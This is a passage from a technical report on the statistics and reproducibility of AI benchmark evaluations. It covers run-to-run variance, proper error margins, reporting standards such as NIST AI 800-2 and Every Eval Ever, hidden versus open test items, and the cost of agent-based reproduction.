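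Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that hardware has a smaller effect once answers are averaged. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with random sampling on six setups that differed in batch size and number of GPUs. Averages of 16 runs varied by 1.7 points across the setups, about what random sampling alone would produce. Averages of 64 runs varied by 0.4 points. But the setups didn't include different types of GPU, so it remains unclear how much the clusters mattered.

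For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend doing at least ten runs with different seeds and reporting the average and standard deviation. Scores varied widely with one or two runs and much less with ten. Yuan and colleagues also recommend doing several runs with randomly sampled answers, or using 32-bit numbers if only one run at temperature zero is possible.

More runs can't make up for having only 30 problems. The starting model's standard error on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points for a single run. Random variation in its answers contributes 4.8 points and, since variances add, the choice of problems contributes $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$, or about 6.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the total only to 6.9. Ten runs are enough to check a published score on the same problems, but they are much less informative about how the model would do on next year's competition.

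### Prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. It is one of the easier tests to run, but common evaluation packages word the prompt differently and use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. When the research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

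Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant. At 77%, one standard error is 3.0 points, so the whole range lies within one standard error of its midpoint. But because all the runs used the same 198 questions, the variation between runs is again a fairer measure. Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated a single implementation, which is good evidence that chance alone could explain the range.

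The test could not have detected a real difference of 2 or 3 points, so it doesn't show that prompts and temperatures have no effect. In Miller's worked example, which also has 198 questions, a paired comparison reliably detects only differences of about 13 points or more with one answer per question, and about 7.5 points or more with ten. Epoch AI reports that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on GPQA Diamond, and that developers' published scores on it agree with independent ones.

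### Modelling the questions

A score with an error margin can estimate either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

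The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$, suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for a change of questions that never happens. An anchor check concerns benchmark accuracy, so a tolerance based on the usual standard error is too generous and can let a faulty harness pass. If the evaluator asks each question $K$ times and the answers to question $i$ have variance $s_i^2$, the appropriate standard error for the average is

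$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{s_i^2}{K}}.$$

For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance $P_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\ln\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = a_m - d_i.$$

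The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties from the data. Keller and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on 22 leading language models with three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, charts three ways of estimating generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond. All three give similar scores. The simple average has the widest intervals, averaging several answers per question narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further.

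The mixed model also shows where the noise comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Asking each question more often would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic task, and adding questions would reduce it more on the table task.

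On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels are wrong.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which uses mixed models to compare several language models at once, discusses an assumption that can fail: a mixed model may use a single number for how similar the questions within a group are. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have very different ones, that number is only an average, whereas Miller's clustered formula works directly from the scores. If the two methods give clearly different standard errors on the same data,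 the evaluator should examine the groups before relying on the narrower interval.

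## What to publish so that a result can be reproduced

The margin an anchor check should allow depends on which items the authors tested and how many times they ran the test. Re-evaluators have that information only if the authors publish it, and few model comparisons include it. Of the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu surveyed in November 2026, only eight reran all the models they compared under one setup, and 22 copied comparison scores. Of the 18 reports not counted as copying, 11 are coded "NR", which apparently means "not reported".

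Copying scores is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a rival model isn't available to run. Türkoğlu therefore also asks reports to state which scores they copied, which takes a sentence and no computing time. Türkoğlu scored the reports on five practices, including outside evaluation and more than one training run. No report met more than three of the five, and 24 met none.

The survey probably makes the field look better than it is, because it covers only models whose documentation links to a paper. In the software library that Türkoğlu sampled from, 80 of 171 model designs have no such link. Two language models did the coding, and a third settled their disagreements. No human has checked the results yet. The first two models agreed on 85% of the reports about rerunning and 82% of those about copying, so the counts could be off by a few.

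### Splits in conference papers

Conference papers document more than they used to. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, published between 2014 and 2024. They looked for seven kinds of information, such as public code, public data and data splits. The share of experimental papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%.

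Reporting of splits improved much less. The share of papers that describe their split grew by 2.19 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by only 0.41 points a year from 2019, when the NeurIPS conference introduced the first reproducibility checklist for authors. Growth sped up at NeurIPS, but at the other four conferences the share fell after they introduced a checklist or guideline, although two of them, IJCAI and ICML, ask about splits. The ICML figure covers only two years.

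The criterion for describing a split was also easy to meet. A paper that gives percentages counts, so "a random 80% for training" is enough, even though nobody could rebuild the test set from it. Gemini judged splits correctly for 87.5% of the 160 papers that the researchers labeled by hand, but most of its errors were undercounts, where it wrongly marked papers as not describing a split because they used no validation set.

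Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. The estimate relies on an earlier study that reproduced 6 of 7 papers with public code and data, and 5 of 15 with public data only. The first rate (86%) comes from only seven papers, so its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%. None of the seven kinds of information concerns trained weights, so the study doesn't show how many papers have checkpoints that others could re-evaluate.

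### Which gaps cause trouble

Collections of published scores also have large gaps. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common file format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it, drawing on 31 reporting formats. Averaged over these formats, 100% of results name the model, but only 27% name the company or program that ran it, and 23% give the temperature. If every result counts equally, 98% lack the company or program.

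Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the new scores with HELM's official ones item by item. They found three different causes of disagreement:

- Entity-Matching asks whether two product listings describe the same thing. The rerun used HELM's own recipe but drew different items, because a change in the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.
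- On a reasoning test, the official record gave the Pythia model zero because its replies were empty. In the rerun the model did reply, and it scored low but above zero.
- On WikiFact, about 92% of the item scores agreed, which fits ordinary randomness in the answers.

With only the average scores, nobody could have told these causes apart.

A metric's name can also be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $L$ is the model's total error on the text and $N$ is the text's length, perplexity is $e^{L/N}$. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words:

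| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama-2's per token but only 1.4 times Llama-2's per word (lower is better). These figures imply that Llama-2 splits this text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into about 1.05, so no single factor converts one measure into the other.

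### A minimum record, filled in

The table below lists what to publish with a score, using an invented model, Heron, that answers written questions about which bird a photograph shows. Its benchmark has 12,000 photographs from 200 sites. The last column gives the failure that each field prevents, with an example from earlier sections where there is one.

| Field | Heron's entry | What can go wrong without it |
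|---|---|---|
| Weight revision | Commit id and SHA-256 hash of the weight file; 16-bit precision | Someone scores the wrong file, as with the mislabeled Pythia-1B checkpoint |
| Test-item identifiers | File name and hash of each of the 1,200 test photographs, with its label | Scores on different items share a name, as with MATH and MATH500 |
| Split file | A list that assigns all 12,000 photographs to training, validation or test, keeping each site whole | A re-evaluator tests on training items, as in the power-line study |
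| Dataset statistics | Mean and standard deviation of each color over the 9,600 training photographs; share of each species in the test | The software scales inputs wrongly, as in the first LeWorldModel reproduction |
| Preprocessing code | The script that shrinks the shorter side to 448 pixels (bicubic, with antialiasing) and crops the center | The new code squashes the pictures, as in the DINO conversion |
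| Harness version | Commit id of the scoring program, and the version of every library it uses | An update changes the items or the metric |
| Prompts | The complete text that the model received, including format markers and worked examples | The format changes the score, as when Mistral-7B got 50.1% or 72.4% on ARC-Challenge |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 512 tokens, seeds 1 to 5 | A different temperature moves the average, by up to 15 points for small reasoning models |
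| Hardware | One A100 GPU, 32 photographs per batch, name and version of the serving software | Rounding differs, or old software ignores a setting, as on Azure |
| Per-item outputs | All 6,000 replies, each with the answer that the harness read and its mark | Nobody can trace a gap or run a paired comparison |
| Number of runs | One training run; five test runs with 931, 940, 936, 934 and 939 correct answers | A lucky run looks typical |

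The test-item list and the split file are both useful. The test-item list shows which items the score covers, which may be only part of the test set. The split file also lists the training and validation items, which another team needs to find photographs that neither its own model nor Heron has seen.

The last row shows how to set the margin for an anchor check. Heron's average is 4,680 correct answers out of 6,000, or 78.0%, and the standard deviation of the five runs is 0.31 points. If a re-evaluator runs the test once with the same setup, the result should lie within

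$$2.78 \times 0.31 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.9$$

points of the average about 95% of the time. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If Heron's developers had published only "78.0% on 1,200 photographs", the re-evaluator would probably have used the ordinary standard error, which gives a margin of 2.3 points. A harness fault that costs 1.5 points would usually fail the first check and pass the second.

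Most of this record is a few short files, and a language model's replies to a few thousand questions rarely take up much space. If authors can't publish all of it, they should start with the hash of the weights, the list of test items and the outputs, because nobody could reconstruct these later. A re-evaluator can often guess a prompt or a temperature and test the guess, but testing can't recover the episodes behind LeWorldModel's published 87%. If a dataset is confidential, as hospital X-rays are, authors can still publish the identifiers for other approved researchers to use.

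### The standards in use

Several standards call for parts of this record. The US draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice document, still cited the draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

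Every Eval Ever comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also from the coalition, that reads the Every Eval Ever database, adds information about each benchmark and marks what is missing. Hugging Face's Community Evals, which began in February 2026, displays scores on each model's page. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how Every Eval Ever connects to Community Evals.

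| Standard | What it asks for | Use so far | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results | The International Network built on it | Other types of evaluation, which NIST plans to cover later |
| International Network | Records of the model version, provider, code commit and settings, and complete logs | Guidance for outside evaluators | Agents, and how to interpret results |
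| Every Eval Ever | A few required fields; settings and per-item outputs if known | About 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models | Anything that the original source left out; only partial support for images and human ratings |
| Evaluation Cards | Nothing; it marks missing information | About 102,000 results | Seed and hardware, in its reproducibility check |
| Community Evals | Dataset, task and score | Open to any model on Hugging Face | Settings and source, which are optional |

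None of the five makes the complete record a condition for publishing a score. The International Network comes closest with its list of what to record, but it tells evaluators to keep their logs without asking them to publish them. It also doesn't say what evaluators with little money should do first.

One piece of its advice can make scores harder to compare. The document suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators who try out prompts tune on 70% to 80% of the items and report the score on the rest. This prevents bias from choosing prompts on the test items. But a quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is only about 50, so the standard error of a 77% score doubles from 3 points to 6. The score also no longer covers the same items as the published one. The document adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. For a small benchmark,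 it would be better to tune on a different dataset and report the score on the complete test set.

Community Evals requires the least information. In the EvalEval Coalition's example, a score of 96.8 on GSM8K has the free-text note "8-shot CoT" (eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning), but the note is optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether it came from the model's developers, another user or an independent check. However, developers can reject proposals and hide results on their own pages, so a re-evaluation that embarrasses them may not appear there. The coalition's conversion tool partly makes up for the missing detail by linking each score to its full Every Eval Ever record, but it supports only four benchmarks so far.

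Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. It also keeps conflicting records, such as LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, along with the harness information that explains the difference. Evaluation Cards attaches each score to a precise path, which shows, for example, that GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A label like this would have prevented much of the MATH500 dispute.

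Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one of the fields needed for a rerun. For ordinary benchmarks, the only required fields are the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, so a result could have both and still lack a weight revision or a list of items. Some of the missing values may exist in a paper's appendix and be lost when someone copies a leaderboard into the database. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the required fields, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

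Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Evaluation Cards applies this 5% threshold to every benchmark without accounting for chance variation, so on a test with 30 problems it will often flag differences that are due to chance.

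Asking authors for more information may not be enough to get it. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend for each of their seven kinds of information before and after each of the five conferences introduced its checklist or guideline. The trend improved in 15 of 35 cases, which is what chance would produce. This may be partly because some practices had little room left to grow, since 91% of the 2024 papers used public datasets. Hardware was the exception, as papers described it increasingly often at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

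Naming a GPU takes a minute, but assembling a split file after the experiments have ended can take days. Having the evaluation software write the record therefore seems more promising. HELM, lm-eval and Inspect already save logs, and Every Eval Ever can convert all three into its format. An evaluator who uses one of them can publish many of the fields in Heron's table with little extra work. The weights' hash, the training split and the dataset statistics still have to come from the developers, because the harness has no record of how they trained the model.

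### Open test items or hidden ones

Publishing test items lets anyone rerun a test, correct its labels or find a fault in its code, but it also makes the items more likely to end up in later models' training data. Keeping the items hidden avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation program takes the second route, grading models on what Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls exclusive data. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary, that testing was to start in summer 2026, and that NIST will add models, datasets and tasks over four phases. NIST warns against reading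 too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

A blind test run by one body removes several of the problems in this report, because every model faces the same items, harness and metric, and developers can't tune their prompts on the questions. But if some of the official answers are wrong, or the program misreads some models' replies, only NIST can find out. Outsiders can't repeat the kind of audit done on the chest X-ray benchmark, which depended on a saved list of studies and on the models' answers. And if the program closes, nobody will be able to add a model to its rankings, as with Perspective.

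Hidden items can also leak when a model is tested on them. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the items there, and they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them. A released checkpoint avoids this problem because the evaluator can run it offline.

Released checkpoints also make it easier to resolve the conflict between keeping a test secret and letting others reproduce its results. Their weights are fixed, so publishing a hidden test doesn't compromise the scores they already have, only those of future models. A test's owner could keep the items secret while the test is in use, then publish them with every model's outputs when a new set replaces them. Others could then check all the old scores on the same weights. The owner could also publish a hash of the item file at the start, so that others can later confirm that the released items are the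 ones used in the evaluation.

This takes a steady supply of new items, which is expensive in fields where experts have to write them. It also delays the checks, so a wrong label could affect rankings for a year before anyone outside notices. Publishing a random half of the items shortens the delay. But a model's scores on the public and private halves can differ by several points, as they did on MCP-Atlas, and it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from leakage.

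### What AI does to the cost of checking

Language models have made it very cheap to check whether a paper documents its work. Coakley and colleagues estimated that feeding all 56,800 papers to Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $220, or less than half a cent per paper, not counting the model's replies. On the hand-labeled papers, the model was right about hardware 97.5% of the time but about the experimental setup only 80%. Türkoğlu required a word-for-word quotation for every judgment and used a program to confirm that each quotation was in the report, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones.

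Rerunning a test costs more but is often still cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing every run in their database of more than 200,000 results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. The estimate leaves out agents, repeated runs and failed attempts, all of which can raise the cost enormously. For ordinary benchmarks, then, the main burden is the time it takes to work out what the authors did, as in the LeWorldModel reproduction.

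AI agents can do much of that work, such as installing old software, reading the source code and comparing it with the paper. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its published code. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Code cost less than the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent, with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it made one model much more accurate and the other less accurate. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against the paper, because the same model might have succeeded with another harness.

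Cheap attempts also raise the risk of an accidental match. If an agent tries one plausible version of an undocumented procedure after another, and each wrong version has a 5% chance of landing within the margin, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions matches is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A human who tries three versions runs a risk of about 14%. The agent should therefore report every version it tried, as Singh did with seven, and check the chosen one against a published score that it didn't use in the search. For example, it could choose the procedure using one benchmark and then predict the model's score on another. If the authors publish the full record, the agent doesn't need to search and can run the stated procedure once.
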